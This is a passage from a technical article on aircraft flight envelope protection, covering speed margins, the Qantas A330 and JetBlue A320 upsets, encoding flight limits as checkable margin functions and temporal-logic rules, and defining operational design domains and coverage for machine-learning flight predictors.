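The jet keeps accelerating for the first few seconds of the pull-up. If its drag with the engines at idle is a tenth of its weight, it gains about 9 more knots and peaks at about 380 knots. This is higher than the peak in the first dive, so it becomes VD.

The new margin of 30 knots is close to the 35 knots that Airbus aircraft have. It is also just enough for the 30-knot gust in EASA's guidance. The margin for gusts still applies because the G400's conditions replace only the dive calculation. Lowering VD from 400 to 380 knots reduces the dynamic pressure at VD by about 10 per cent, so the manufacturer can build a lighter structure.

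But that lighter structure is adequate only while the software works, so the FAA requires that failures affecting the margin occur less than once in 100,000 flight hours. The system must alert the pilots when it fails, and the flight manual must specify a lower VMO that restores the margin an unprotected aircraft would need. For the example jet that margin is 50 knots, so VMO falls to 330 knots.

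| Example jet | VMO (knots) | VD (knots) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Designed without speed protection | 350 | 400 |
| Designed with it, protection working | 350 | 380 |
| Designed with it, protection failed | 330 | 380 |

Any program that checks this jet's speed against VMO therefore needs to know whether the protection is working.

The permitted failure rate has varied between aircraft. For the A380, the FAA accepted up to one failure in 1,000 flight hours, provided that the system alerted the pilots, they slowed down, and the aircraft never took off with the protection inoperative. Boeing objected that its 777 had to meet a stricter rate of one in 100,000 hours. The FAA answered that Boeing had not offered such alerts for the 777, and that the overall level of protection was essentially the same. The G400 must both meet the stricter rate and provide the alerts, though the FAA may allow it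 to take off with the protection inoperative if the cockpit displays and warnings use the reduced speeds.

### Testing speeds that the software will not allow

The margin between VC and VD is partly calculated, but the rules also require test pilots to demonstrate it. They must fly to a speed called VDF, which must be at least as far above VMO as VD is above VC. With a VD of 380 knots and the A350's settings, the example jet would settle at 370 knots with the stick fully forward, so it could not reach 380.

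Test crews can switch the protection off or modify it, but then they are testing a different control law from the one airline pilots will use. The Aviation Rulemaking Advisory Committee's report, from a working group that included manufacturers and aviation authorities, recommended allowing this for handling and flutter tests. The manufacturers wanted to limit such handling tests. They argued that a special control law for testing would be less mature and could add risk, and that a protected aircraft would spend only a few seconds at the highest speeds, after a rare gust. They also warned that the extra work could lead a manufacturer to leave out protection at high Mach numbers, and said this had already happened on a recent US programme. Their argument is self-interested, but if the account is accurate, a demanding test led to a less protected aircraft. For flutter, the group concluded that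 tests should reach the full speed even if that required modified controls.

Airbus tests the protection software by flying the prescribed dives with the protections in their normal state, to confirm that the aircraft does not exceed VD or MD. It flies these dives only after other flights have cleared the test aircraft across its whole range of speeds.

Manufacturers still need to measure stall speed because they base other operating speeds on it, so test crews set the A380's angle-of-attack limit high enough for the wing to reach its maximum lift.

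### Degraded control laws and stall warning

Envelope protection depends on sensors and computers that can fail. The Airbus A330 has three main flight-control computers, two secondary ones, and three levels of control law. Normal law includes all the protections. After certain faults, the computers change to alternate law, which lacks some protections, including the one for angle of attack. After further faults, they change to direct law, in which the control surfaces follow the stick without envelope protection. According to *In-flight upset* (2011), an accident report by the Australian Transport Safety Bureau, the system changes to a lower law when it can no longer provide the protections reliably enough.

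Pulling the stick fully back is safe in normal law but can stall the aircraft in alternate law. The A380 and the A321neo XLR don't need a stall warning in normal operation because the software prevents the stall. If a failure disables that protection, the aircraft must give a conventional stall warning, unless the manufacturer has shown the failure to be extremely improbable. On the A380, the warning must come early enough that a pilot who reacts one second later can avoid a stall, even in a turn with the speed falling by 3 knots per second. On the XLR in icing conditions, the warning must come at least 3 knots or 3 per cent above the stall speed.

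When an aircraft trims itself, the controls feel the same to the pilot as it slows down, so they give little warning of low speed. The A380's certification conditions therefore require a separate alert when speed, thrust and height are all low.

### The Qantas A330 in 2008

On 7 October 2008, a Qantas A330 was cruising at 37,000 feet over the Indian Ocean and was not close to a stall when its computers pushed the nose down. The command lasted less than two seconds but threw almost everyone who was not strapped in against the ceiling. At least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew were injured, 12 people seriously.

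Three units each sent the flight-control computers air data, including an angle-of-attack reading. One unit began sending short bursts of false values. The ATSB concluded that the unit had probably labelled the value of one quantity as another. Its angle-of-attack reading jumped to 50.6 degrees while the true angle was about 2.3.

A common way to use three readings is to take the middle one, which would have rejected the false value. Airbus had a reason not to do this. Two of the A330's three sensors sit close together on the right side of the fuselage, so when the aircraft slips sideways, both can be wrong by a similar amount and outvote the correct one on the left. The computers used the average of one left and one right reading instead, with these safeguards:

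1. If either reading strayed too far from the middle of the three, the computers ignored both and used the last good value for 1.2 seconds.
2. If a reading stayed wrong for more than one second, the computers rejected its source for the rest of the flight.
3. After the 1.2 seconds, the computers accepted one new average without comparing it with the third reading, then returned to normal operation.

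The computers could handle a single short spike or a reading that stayed wrong, but not two short spikes 1.2 seconds apart, because the second was present when they accepted a value without comparing it. The resulting value was (50.6 + 2.3) / 2, or about 26 degrees. A value above 30 would have made the computers drop to alternate law and lose the protection, but at 26 the protection stayed active and commanded 4 degrees of nose-down elevator. A separate function that counters a tendency to pitch up at high Mach numbers added 6 more. For about 1.8 seconds, the pilot's stick had no effect on pitch.

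The system's redundancy did not prevent this. Each computer has two channels that check each other. Separate teams had written the channels' software, but they worked from the same specification, which contained the flaw. The channels eventually disagreed because they sampled the data at slightly different times, and another computer took over the elevators. That computer ran the same algorithm, and the aircraft pitched down again less than three minutes later.

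The limit was correct and the software enforced it as designed, but the aircraft was far from that limit. The faulty unit had also marked its false air data as valid. Telling pilots to slow down after a failure, as the G400's conditions do, only helps if the system detects the failure.

The ATSB found that this was the only such event in more than 28 million A330 and A340 flight hours, which was within the rate the certification rules allowed for an event of this severity. It considered a worse outcome very unlikely. In later simulations just above 500 feet, the aircraft lost less than 100 feet of altitude. Below 500 feet, the angle-of-attack protection waits two seconds before it acts.

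Within eight days, Airbus told crews to switch off a unit that showed signs of the fault. The permanent fix was a new algorithm that has no 1.2-second hold and rejects a source for the rest of the flight if its angle-of-attack readings are inconsistent or oscillate (ATSB, 2011).

### The A320 event of October 2025

On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue A320 pitched down without a command from its crew. The autopilot stayed engaged and the aircraft lost altitude only briefly, but it diverted to Tampa and some passengers went to hospital, according to Runway Girl Network's *EASA issues Emergency AD for software fix on A320 Family aircraft*. Airbus's analysis found that intense solar radiation could corrupt data that the flight controls depend on.

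The suspected fault was in an elevator aileron computer, which moves those surfaces. EASA says a software update had introduced the susceptibility. According to EASA (2026), in the worst case an uncommanded elevator movement could load the structure beyond its strength. EASA describes the computer's malfunction as a possible contributing factor, so the cause is less certain than in the Qantas case. EASA does not attribute the pitch-down to envelope protection.

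EASA's emergency directive (2025) classed computers running software version L104 as affected and those running L103+ as serviceable. ch-aviation's *Airbus recalls around 6,000 A320s* reported that airlines had to make the required change before an aircraft's first flight on 30 November or ground it. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026) likewise required operators to replace or modify each affected computer.

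Comparing three sensors would not catch this kind of fault, because the data can become corrupted after the computer receives it. A limit check on the same computer could also use the corrupted values and pass a command that a separate computer with intact data would reject.

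## Writing the limits as constraints a program can check

A program can compare an aircraft's state with a limit once somebody has written the limit as a formula. The usual form is a margin function, h, whose value is positive inside the limit, zero on it and negative beyond it. For the maximum operating speed it is

h = VMO − V

The example jet has a VMO of 350 knots, so its margin is 20 knots at 330 knots and −15 knots at 365 knots.

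### A margin function for each limit

Each edge of the V-n diagram needs its own function, and so does the Mach limit. We have not yet given the example jet a Mach limit, so we assume an MMO of 0.82.

| Limit | Margin function | Example jet at 60,000 kg, flaps retracted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Maximum operating speed | VMO − V | 350 − V |
| Maximum operating Mach number | MMO − M | 0.82 − M |
| Highest structural load | n_max − n | 2.5 − n |
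| Lowest structural load | n − n_min | n + 1, up to 350 knots |
| Stall, wing lifting upwards | (V / V_S)² − n | (V / 142)² − n |
| Stall, wing pushing downwards | n + (V / V_neg)² | n + (V / 174)² |

V_S is the stall speed at 1 g, and V_neg is the lowest speed at which the wing can produce −1 g.

In *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026) used functions of this form on the X-62 VISTA, an F-16 fighter modified to test automated flight. They wrote the load limits as in the table, a minimum altitude as H − H_min, a ceiling as H_max − H, and a geofence (a line on the map that the aircraft may not cross) as the aircraft's distance from the line.

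Many researchers take aircraft limits from the Base of Aircraft Data (BADA), a set of performance models that EUROCONTROL maintains for simulating air traffic. *Formation Mission Design for Commercial Aircraft using Switched Optimal Control Techniques* (Cerezo-Magaña, Olivares and Staffetti, 2024) uses BADA to limit calibrated airspeed, Mach number, mass, thrust, lift coefficient and bank angle. BADA is less useful for enforcing certified limits. The flight-envelope section of EUROCONTROL's *User Manual for the Base of Aircraft Data (BADA) Revision 3.8* gives speeds and altitudes but no structural load factor, and it warns that a particular aircraft's certified limits may differ from those listed.

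### Why speed and load need a joint check

Suppose a learned predictor forecasts that the example jet will be flying at 190 knots and 2.2 g in ten seconds. If a program compares each value with its own range, the forecast passes. The speed is between the stall speed of 142 knots and the VMO of 350, and the load factor is between −1 and 2.5. But the most that the wing can produce at 190 knots is

(190 / 142)² ≈ 1.79 g

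so the stall margin is 1.79 − 2.2 = −0.41 g, and the forecast is impossible. The jet would have to fly at 142 × √2.2 ≈ 211 knots to reach 2.2 g.

On the V-n diagram, the separate ranges for airspeed and load factor form a rectangle, and about a tenth of it is beyond the stall boundary. Separate ranges for altitude and Mach number also include combinations that aren't allowed. *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (2023) therefore defines a flight envelope as the allowable combinations of altitude and Mach number, and draws it as an irregular hexagon.

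A single range is enough if the variable already combines the others. The lift coefficient does, because the value the jet needs depends on its load factor, weight, speed and air density:

C_L = 2nW / (ρV²S)

A program can also check the stall margin by comparing the lift coefficient the jet needs with the maximum its wing can reach. At 190 knots and 2.2 g, the jet would need a lift coefficient of 1.84, but its wing can reach only 1.5.

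### Combining and scaling the margins

The aircraft is inside all its limits when its smallest margin is positive:

h = min(h₁, h₂, …, h_k)

Singletary and colleagues combined their limits this way. For some rules, meeting any one of several limits is enough, so the combined margin is the largest of the individual margins. For example, *From Requirements to Autonomous Flight* (Dutle, Titolo and colleagues, 2020) requires an unmanned aircraft to stay at least 250 feet horizontally or 50 feet vertically from other aircraft.

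The sign of the minimum is correct in any units, but its size means little if one margin is in knots and another in g. At 335 knots and 2.3 g, the example jet has 15 knots and 0.2 g to spare, so the minimum is 0.2. The load factor would almost always supply the minimum because its numbers are small. To make the margins comparable, the program divides each by a reference amount in the same unit.

The reference amounts determine which limit counts as the nearest:

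- **The limit itself.** The results are 15/350 ≈ 0.04 for speed and 0.2/2.5 = 0.08 for load, so the speed limit is nearer.
- **The likely measurement error.** If this is 3 knots and 0.1 g, the results are 5 and 2, so the load limit is nearer.
- **The rate of change.** If the speed is rising by 1 knot per second and the load factor by 0.5 g per second, the jet is 15 seconds from VMO and 0.4 seconds from its load limit.

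For their geofence, Singletary and colleagues converted the distance into a time to collision. Expressing a margin as time suits alarms because the crew can see how long they have to act, but the calculation uses a rate of change, which is usually noisier than the measurements themselves. Dividing a margin by a positive number never changes whether a state passes.

Training algorithms and trajectory optimisers need gradients, and the gradient of a minimum depends only on the smallest margin. *Power Line Inspection Tasks with Multi-Aerial Robot Systems via Signal Temporal Logic* (2023) uses a smooth approximation instead, which for a minimum is

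h ≈ −(1/c) ln(e^(−c h₁) + … + e^(−c h_k))

The smooth minimum is always slightly below the true minimum. With two scaled margins of 0.05 and c = 10, it is 0.05 − (ln 2)/10 ≈ −0.02, so an acceptable state appears to break a limit. With c = 100, it is 0.043. The final pass-or-fail decision should therefore use the exact minimum.

### What to do when a margin is negative

A prediction that breaks a physical limit is wrong, and the program should reject it instead of lowering the 2.2 g in the example to 1.79 and passing the result on. The error may be in the speed rather than the load factor, and the altered forecast would look like a valid one of an aircraft on the edge of a stall. Preventing the model from predicting impossible pairs of speed and load factor should be handled in its training and structure.

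A prediction of 365 knots exceeds only a certified limit, so the program must raise an alarm and leave the value unchanged. Clipping it to 350 knots would erase the warning and corrupt anything calculated from the forecast. For example, a 15-knot error shifts the predicted position by about 460 metres over one minute.

An aircraft can exceed its structural limits, just as it can exceed VMO. A forecast of 3 g at 300 knots is above the certified limit of 2.5 g, but the wing can produce about 4.5 g at that speed, so the forecast may be correct.

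If a command would take the aircraft beyond a limit, the program must change the command. This is easiest for load factor. Singletary and colleagues capped the commanded load factor, because in their model of the aircraft the actual load factor approaches the commanded one without overshooting. In flight, with limits of 0.2 and 4 g, the measured value still overshot by fractions of a g, so a program that caps commands should leave a margin inside the limits.

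Speed is harder to limit because it responds slowly to commands. By the time the jet reaches VMO, it may be descending too steeply for any permitted command to stop it accelerating past the limit. The program has to act while a safe command still exists. This requires an invariant set, which is a set of states from which some permitted command can always keep the aircraft inside its limits.

### Getting the inputs right

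**Airspeed.** VMO and the stall speeds are calibrated airspeeds, so V must be too. Indicated airspeed, the instrument's uncorrected reading, is usually close to calibrated airspeed, but true airspeed can be much higher. At Mach 0.78 and 35,000 feet, the example jet's true airspeed is about 450 knots and its calibrated airspeed is about 264. The BADA manual gives the formulas for converting between the two, which require the air's pressure and density. If the trajectory data contains only ground speed, the program must also correct for wind.

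Even with the correct airspeed, the simple stall formula permits too high a load factor at high altitude. In this example it gives (264 / 142)² ≈ 3.5 g, but buffet would begin at a much lower load factor. The program therefore also needs the manufacturer's buffet measurements. EASA defines the onset of buffet as the lowest level of shaking that the crew consistently notice in smooth air.

The program should recalculate the stall speed as the jet burns fuel, using 142 × √(m / 60,000) knots for a mass of m kilograms. At 45,000 kilograms, the wing can produce 2.39 g at 190 knots. The forecast of 2.2 g is then possible, so a program without the weight cannot rule it out. With the flaps extended, the wing might reach 2.2 g even at 60,000 kilograms, but the structural limit would fall to 2.0 g, so the program would have to raise an alarm instead of rejecting the forecast.

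Radar tracks do not include weight or flap position. EUROCONTROL's *Source code for pyBADA.bada3*, a Python version of BADA, infers the flap configuration from the phase of flight, height and speed. That is reasonable for simulating traffic, but a crew may extend the flaps earlier or later than the code assumes. If the weight is unknown, the program can use the lowest possible weight when checking whether a prediction is impossible. It will then miss some bad predictions, but it will not reject one that could be true. When checking a command for stall, it can use the highest possible weight. This will restrict some safe commands, but it will not permit one that would stall a heavy aircraft.

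Flight manuals and performance databases often tabulate limits only at certain points. BADA's pre-computed tables cover three weights and one speed profile, while its physics-based formulas work at any weight, speed and altitude, according to the ICAO workshop presentation *BADA aircraft performance data for ATC systems*.

A program that uses a table has to interpolate between the points, usually with a straight line, and the direction of the error depends on how the limit curves. The stall boundary curves upwards, so a straight line between two of its points lies above it. If a table listed the boundary only at 142 knots (1 g) and 225 knots (2.5 g), interpolation would give a limit of 1.87 g at 190 knots instead of 1.79 g, and some impossible predictions would pass.

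The speed limit bends the other way. It is 350 knots up to just under 25,000 feet, where the Mach limit takes over, and falls to 312 knots by 30,000 feet. A straight line from 20,000 to 30,000 feet gives 331 knots at 25,000 feet, below the real limit of 347, so it would cause false alarms. Extra points near the bends reduce both errors. Outside the table's range, the program should report that it has no limit to apply instead of extending the last line.

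**Sensor tolerance.** A margin has to be larger than the errors in the values that go into it. At 190 knots, a speed error of 3 knots changes the stall margin by about 0.06 g, a 2 per cent weight error changes it by about 0.04 g, and the load factor itself might be wrong by 0.05 g. If all three errors act in the same direction, they total about 0.14 g.

When the program checks a command, it should require at least that much margin. When it checks a prediction against physics, it should reject the prediction only if the margin is below −0.14 g. The forecast of 2.2 g has a margin of −0.41 g and clearly fails. A forecast of 1.85 g has a margin of −0.06 g, which ordinary errors in the inputs could explain.

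### Rules about time

Load and stall limits apply at every instant, because a wing can bend or stall in less than a second. But a gust can push an aircraft over VMO for a moment without harm. EASA's buffet rules also allow for brief excursions, and require that probable accidental ones do not make the flight unsafe. A program that raised the same alarm for one second above VMO as for thirty would annoy its users with alarms about harmless excursions.

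Signal temporal logic (STL) is a notation for rules about values that change over time. *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (2026) credits it to a 2004 paper by Maler and Nickovic. *Signal Temporal Logic Compliant Co-design of Planning and Control* (2025) uses a version whose basic statements have the form h ≥ 0, where h can be any margin function. Rules are built from these statements using "and", "or", "not" and "until". The symbol □[a,b] means "at every moment between a and b seconds from now", and ◇[a,b] means "at some moment between a and b seconds from now".

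A rule for the example jet might be: at any time in the next minute, if the speed is above VMO, it must return to VMO or below within ten seconds. In symbols, this is

□[0,60] ( V > VMO → ◇[0,10] (VMO − V ≥ 0) )

The ten seconds are only an illustration and do not come from the airworthiness rules.

STL also gives the whole rule a margin, called its robustness. For "always", this is the smallest margin in the interval, and for "at some moment", it is the largest. For this rule, the program finds the largest speed margin in each ten-second period that starts within the minute, then takes the smallest of these. *Average-based Robustness for Continuous-Time Signal Temporal Logic* (2019) states that the aircraft keeps the rule if the result is positive and breaks it if the result is negative.

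Suppose a forecast has the jet accelerating by 2.5 knots per second, about the rate in the 7.5-degree dive, and then slowing at the same rate. If the speed peaks at 360 knots, it is above VMO for eight seconds. The worst ten-second period starts one second before the speed passes VMO and ends one second after it returns. At both ends the speed is 2.5 knots below VMO, so the robustness is +2.5 knots. If the speed peaks at 365 knots, it is above VMO for twelve seconds. The worst ten-second period then falls entirely within those twelve seconds, and the robustness is −2.5 knots.

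According to *Learning-'N-Flying* (2021), if a trajectory has a robustness of r, any trajectory that stays within r of it at every time step also satisfies the rule. The jet that peaks at 360 knots could therefore fly up to 2.5 knots faster than forecast throughout and still comply.

On its own, the rule would allow the jet to fly at 500 knots for nine seconds. It needs a companion that keeps the speed below VD at every moment:

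□[0,60] (VD − V ≥ 0)

Timed rules can also cover damage that builds up through a sequence of control inputs. The *A300-600 Flight Manual* (2003) cautions that rapid, large, alternating control inputs may break the structure at any speed, even below the manoeuvring speed VA. Such a sequence could pass a check of speed and load factor at every moment, but a timed rule could forbid a large rudder movement in one direction within a few seconds of a large movement in the other.

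### Turning sentences into formulas

Most rules start as sentences, and small changes in wording can change the formula. *Automated Translation of NL Requirements to Runtime Monitors*, a paper on NASA's software, gives the example of an autopilot that must bring the airspeed to "at least" 100 metres per second "within" 10 seconds if it "is below" 100. In NASA (2023), a slide presentation on the same subject, the airspeed must rise "above" 100 in "less than" 10 seconds if it "drops below" 100. An autopilot that restored exactly 100 metres per second after exactly 10 seconds would satisfy only the paper's version.

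Another NASA presentation raises the question of whether a condition applies the whole time it is true or only at the moment it becomes true. Given a rule that an alarm must sound when the speed exceeds VMO, one programmer might program a single beep as the speed crosses the limit, and another a tone that lasts until the speed drops below it.

NASA's Formal Requirements Elicitation Tool (FRET) requires the writer to enter each requirement in a restricted form of English that specifies when the rule applies, what triggers it, which component it governs, how quickly the component must respond and what must then be true. The overspeed rule would read roughly: "in flight mode, whenever V > VMO, the aircraft shall within 10 seconds satisfy V <= VMO". FRET shows the meaning in a diagram and translates the requirement into temporal logic.

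Some of FRET's formulas refer only to the past, so a program can check them during flight. For example, it can check whether the speed has been above VMO for all of the last ten seconds. A rule about the next ten seconds would need measurements that don't exist yet. A forecast already includes those later values, so the program can check it against the original rule.

Dutle and colleagues describe how NASA planned to turn these requirements into monitoring code for unmanned aircraft. The names in a FRET requirement are arbitrary, so engineers must connect each one to a real signal in the aircraft's software. A correct formula can still fail if, for example, somebody connects V to true airspeed. In the paper's own example, the sentence requires a separation of "at least" 250 feet, but the formula requires more than 250. This errs on the safe side and hardly matters for separation, but the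 same mistake in a speed rule would set off an alarm at exactly VMO, which is a permitted speed.

Writing rules formally also takes more statements than the original text suggests. Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues (2025) report in *Adventures in FRET and Specification* that they needed 42 formal requirements to capture the 14 their industrial partner had supplied for a jet engine controller. They found the additional detail in the partner's test cases and discussions with experts. The original requirements named two operating modes but did not specify when the controller should switch between them.

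### Encoding errors and how tests reveal them

An encoding error can make a check too strict or too lenient. Engineers usually find an overly strict check quickly, because it rejects normal states when they run the program on recordings of ordinary flights. An overly lenient check still accepts those recordings, so engineers can find the error only by testing states that should fail.

| Error | Effect on the example jet | How it shows up |
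| --- | --- | --- |
| Sign reversed in the speed margin | 340 knots fails and 360 passes | tests just below and just above VMO |
| Speed in knots, stall speed in metres per second | wing appears able to produce 6.8 g at 190 knots | 190 knots with 2.2 g passes |
| Speed in metres per second, stall speed in knots | wing appears able to produce only 0.47 g at 190 knots | ordinary level flight fails |
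| True airspeed compared with VMO | 450 knots against a limit of 350 in normal cruise | constant alarms at altitude, none in sea-level tests |
| Stall speed fixed at its 60,000 kg value | possible loads fail when the jet is lighter | false rejections late in long flights |
| Flap position ignored | 2.2 g passes with flaps extended | a test just above 2.0 g with flaps extended |
| Load factor missing from the lift coefficient | 0.84 instead of 1.84 at 190 knots and 2.2 g | the result stays the same when n changes |

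Published software makes some of these errors easy to make. The lift coefficient function in pyBADA defaults to a load factor of 1. It also takes speeds in metres per second, while OpenAP, an open-source alternative to BADA, takes them in knots. If a programmer moves a calculation from one library to the other without converting the speeds, the speeds will be wrong by a factor of nearly two.

Taking a maximum or minimum can hide a unit error. For jets above 15,000 feet, BADA sets the minimum speed to the larger of two values, a stall-based speed in knots and a buffet limit given as a Mach number. The manual warns that they must be in the same unit. If a programmer forgets to convert the Mach number, the program might compare 180 with 0.6. The stall value is then always larger, so the buffet limit never takes effect.

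BADA also gives stall speeds as minimum speeds rather than 1-g stall speeds. The lowest speed in a stall test is typically a few per cent below the 1-g value because the wing no longer supports the aircraft's full weight. If the listed speed for the example jet were 6 per cent too low for the stall formula, the program would allow 2.03 g at 190 knots. It would still reject 2.2 g, so the standard example would not reveal the error, but a test at 1.9 g would.

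BADA uses zero to mark some values as unavailable, including the weight-dependent maximum altitude. If a program treats that zero as an altitude limit, every flight fails the check, which is easy to notice. A missing limit can also make every state pass. For example, the acceleration check in pyBADA returns "acceptable" for all military aircraft because BADA 3 defines no limit for them.

NaN ("not a number") can cause the same problem. A programmer might write the stall margin as h = V − V_S√n, which gives the margin in knots and works when the load factor n is positive. When n is negative, the square root has no real value, and many numerical libraries return NaN. Any greater-than or less-than comparison with NaN is false, so a check that rejects the state if h < 0 will let it through. A check that accepts the state only if h ≥ 0 will reject it.

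One error can also hide another. In pyBADA, the function that calculates holding speed above 34,000 feet stores a Mach number as MHold but then reads M, which it appears never to set. Python should stop with an error the first time a test reaches that line. If only the name were corrected, the function would run but return the wrong speed, because it treats a speed in metres per second as knots and converts it again. A holding speed of 230 knots would come out as 118. To find this second error, a test must compare the result with a separate calculation above 34,000 feet.

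## Defining where the predictor may be used, and what regulators ask

A forecast can pass every limit check and still be wrong if the training data contained nothing like the current conditions. Suppose ice has cut the example jet's maximum lift by a fifth. A forecast of 2.0 g at 205 knots passes the stall check for a clean wing, which can produce 2.08 g at that speed, but the iced wing stalls at 1.67 g. If the model wasn't trained on flights in ice, there is no evidence that its forecasts are accurate in those conditions. Engineers therefore also state the conditions in which a model is designed to work, called its operational design domain (ODD).

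The example from here on is a predictor that takes the jet's last 30 seconds of flight data and forecasts its airspeed and load factor ten seconds ahead. If the forecast passes a limit, a display warns the crew. The predictor has no connection to the autopilot.

### How the domain differs from the flight envelope

The model's operational design domain is the range of conditions in which the designers have grounds to rely on it, as distinct from the certified envelope, within which the aircraft may fly. *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products*, by Kaakai and colleagues, sorts the domain's parameters into three groups. Environmental parameters include wind, temperature, ice and dust, as well as brightness and blur for a camera. Operational parameters include altitude, Mach number and angle of attack. System health parameters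 describe the failures the model must cope with, such as a broken sensor or a damaged control surface.

A V-n diagram omits most of the conditions that define where a learned predictor may be used. For example, a network that finds runway edges in a camera image depends on the type of runway, its markings, the light and a clean lens. On an approach in fog, the aircraft can be well inside its flight envelope while the image shows no runway.

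If the jet has speed protection, the example predictor's accuracy depends on system health. When that protection has failed, a model trained only on flights where it worked would forecast a recovery that does not happen. The designers must either give the model the protection's status as an input or exclude flights with failed protection from the predictor's permitted use.

The domain is often smaller than the envelope. Kaakai and colleagues describe a take-off function whose specified altitudes start at 1,300 feet below sea level. Its designers have too few records of take-offs below sea level, so they restrict the model to sea level and above, and other software has to handle lower altitudes.

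The region where the predictor may be used can also be larger than the certified flight envelope. The example predictor is meant to warn that the jet will exceed 350 knots, so it has to be accurate above that speed. Airline recordings contain little data at those speeds, so most of it would have to come from flight tests and simulation.

### Classes of data point

Kaakai and colleagues classify data points by where they lie relative to the model's domain. In their take-off example, the domain covers Mach 0 to 0.4 and altitudes from sea level to 15,000 feet.

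| Class | Meaning | Take-off example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nominal | inside the domain, and correct | Mach 0.225 at 14,000 feet |
| Edge case | one parameter at its extreme | Mach 0.1 at sea level |
| Feasible corner case | several parameters at their extremes, in a state that can occur | Mach 0.4 at sea level |
| Infeasible corner case | several parameters at their extremes, in a state that cannot occur | Mach 0 at 15,000 feet, where there are no runways |
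| Outlier | outside the domain | Mach 0.5 at sea level, in a heavy cargo aircraft |
| Inlier | inside the domain only because of a data error | 20,000 feet recorded as 2,000 |
| Novelty | inside the domain only because its description lacks a parameter | Mach 0.3 at 14,000 feet in unusually warm air, with temperature unlisted |

(The formal definition of a corner case requires only one parameter at its extreme, which would make every edge case a corner case as well. The examples make clear that it means two or more.)

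The same point can be classed differently for different parts of the system. For example, Mach 0.1 at sea level is an edge case for the model but nominal for the larger function, which also covers airports below sea level.

An outlier may reveal a mistake in the specification. If cargo aircraft routinely exceed Mach 0.4 during take-off, the designers either meant to exclude them or forgot them. If they forgot, they have to extend the domain and collect more data.

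Inliers and novelties are harder to find because they pass a range check. Comparing the altitude with an independent source can expose an inlier. A novelty may be undetectable in flight because the designers did not know to measure the parameter that would reveal it. The iced wing is a novelty if the example predictor's domain lists only speed, altitude, weight and flap position. Experts therefore have to provide much of the protection by looking for missing parameters before training.

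### Deriving the domain step by step

In *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation*, Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2026) at the German Aerospace Center set out a procedure for defining where a predictor may be used. They tried it on PyCASX, a collision-avoidance system in which neural networks replace large advisory tables like those of ACAS Xu.

1. **Describe the operation.** The developers identify the users and their tasks, and write scenarios, including some outside the intended conditions. PyCASX advises a pilot, who decides whether the manoeuvre is safe to fly.
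2. **List the conditions for the whole system.** Each row of a table includes or excludes something. PyCASX includes altitudes from 10,000 to 66,000 feet and excludes adverse weather.
3. **Divide the system into functions.** Only the choice of advisory uses neural networks in PyCASX. Position sensing and the cockpit display are conventional.
4. **Derive a separate domain for each learned part.** PyCASX's vertical network needs the height difference between the two aircraft and not their altitudes. Each can climb or descend at up to 5,000 feet per minute and the network looks one minute ahead, so the range is 10,000 feet either way. The table also gains columns for each parameter's source and statistical distribution.
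5. **Choose the model's inputs and structure.** Some conditions in the domain never become inputs, but the training data still has to include them.

EASA calls the list in step 2 the operational domain and uses "operational design domain" only for the learned part in step 4. The car industry uses the second term for the whole vehicle, so documents from the two fields are easy to misread.

The horizontal network's domain has sixteen parameters, compared with six in an earlier domain for the same kind of system. One of the sixteen is aircraft type, without which helicopter tracks could enter the training data unnoticed. Werner and colleagues judged that they had fully met eight of the eleven EASA requirements they considered and partly met the other three.

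Some entries would not be acceptable in a real application. The domain sets the pilot's reaction time to zero, in line with earlier research, so strictly speaking it excludes every flight with a human pilot. It also assumes error-free GPS. Bad weather is excluded, and the system must be off in excluded conditions, so the crew would then have no collision avoidance. The table does make these assumptions easy to find. However, as Werner and colleagues acknowledge, it cannot represent conditions that link parameters, a weakness it shares with separate ranges for speed and load factor.

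For the example predictor, part of the table might look like this:

| Condition | Aircraft | Predictor's domain | Reason for the difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Airspeed | up to 350 knots | 150 to 400 knots | must forecast overspeeds |
| Load factor | −1 to 2.5 g | 0 to 2.5 g | almost no data below 0 g |
| Flaps | all positions | retracted | little data on each position |
| Icing | permitted | excluded | no flight data with ice |
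| Air data | flight may continue after one sensor fails | all sensors agree | model trained on healthy sensors |

The aircraft must detect each excluded condition and tell the crew that the predictor is off. Excluding ice is easy to specify, but it requires an ice detector and leaves the crew without forecasts in weather where they might want them.

### Why coverage is hard

An engineer can test ordinary software partly by checking that the tests have run every line of code. This check reveals little about a neural network. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that nearly every input exercises all of the network to some degree, so a single test can reach 100 per cent coverage. Engineers therefore try to cover the domain instead, by dividing each parameter into ranges and looking for data in every combination of ranges,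 or cell.

The number of cells grows quickly with the number of parameters. Ten parameters with ten ranges each make ten billion cells. A hundred airliners flying ten hours a day and recording one point per second would produce 3.6 million points a day. Even if every point landed in a new cell, filling all the cells would take more than seven years. In practice, most points would fall into the same few cells, because airliners spend most of their time in steady cruise.

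Many cells can stay empty because their parameters depend on one another. Crews do not extend the flaps at Mach 0.8, and the margin functions rule out other combinations. At 60,000 kilograms, the example jet can produce at most 1.98 g at 200 knots, so no flight at that weight can enter the cell for 180 to 200 knots and 2.0 to 2.5 g. At 45,000 kilograms, it can produce about 2.6 g at the same speed, so the cell needs data for that weight.

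Some cells are improbable but physically possible. An aircraft banked at 70 degrees, nose down and above VMO is rare in any set of records, but the crew would need the forecast then more than at most other times. Deleting rare cells would remove many such emergencies, so it is much safer to delete only those that are physically impossible, provided the physics is right.

### A measurement on a collision-avoidance system

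Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, turned this into a procedure. The engineers merge parameters that describe similar things, work out how the others depend on one another, and remove combinations that cannot occur or do not matter. They then cut what remains into cells and compute

coverage = cells containing at least one data point / cells remaining

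The target is 1. Any shortfall gives engineers a list of empty cells that they can turn into new test scenarios. They need the certification authority's agreement to remove cells that are merely unlikely.

Stefani and colleagues applied the procedure to VerticalCAS, an experimental system that tells pilots to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft. It has five variables:

| Variable | Ranges at first | Ranges used |
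| --- | --- | --- |
| Height difference, up to 1,500 feet either way | 100 | 100 |
| Own vertical speed | 32 | 32 |
| Other aircraft's vertical speed | 32 | 1 |
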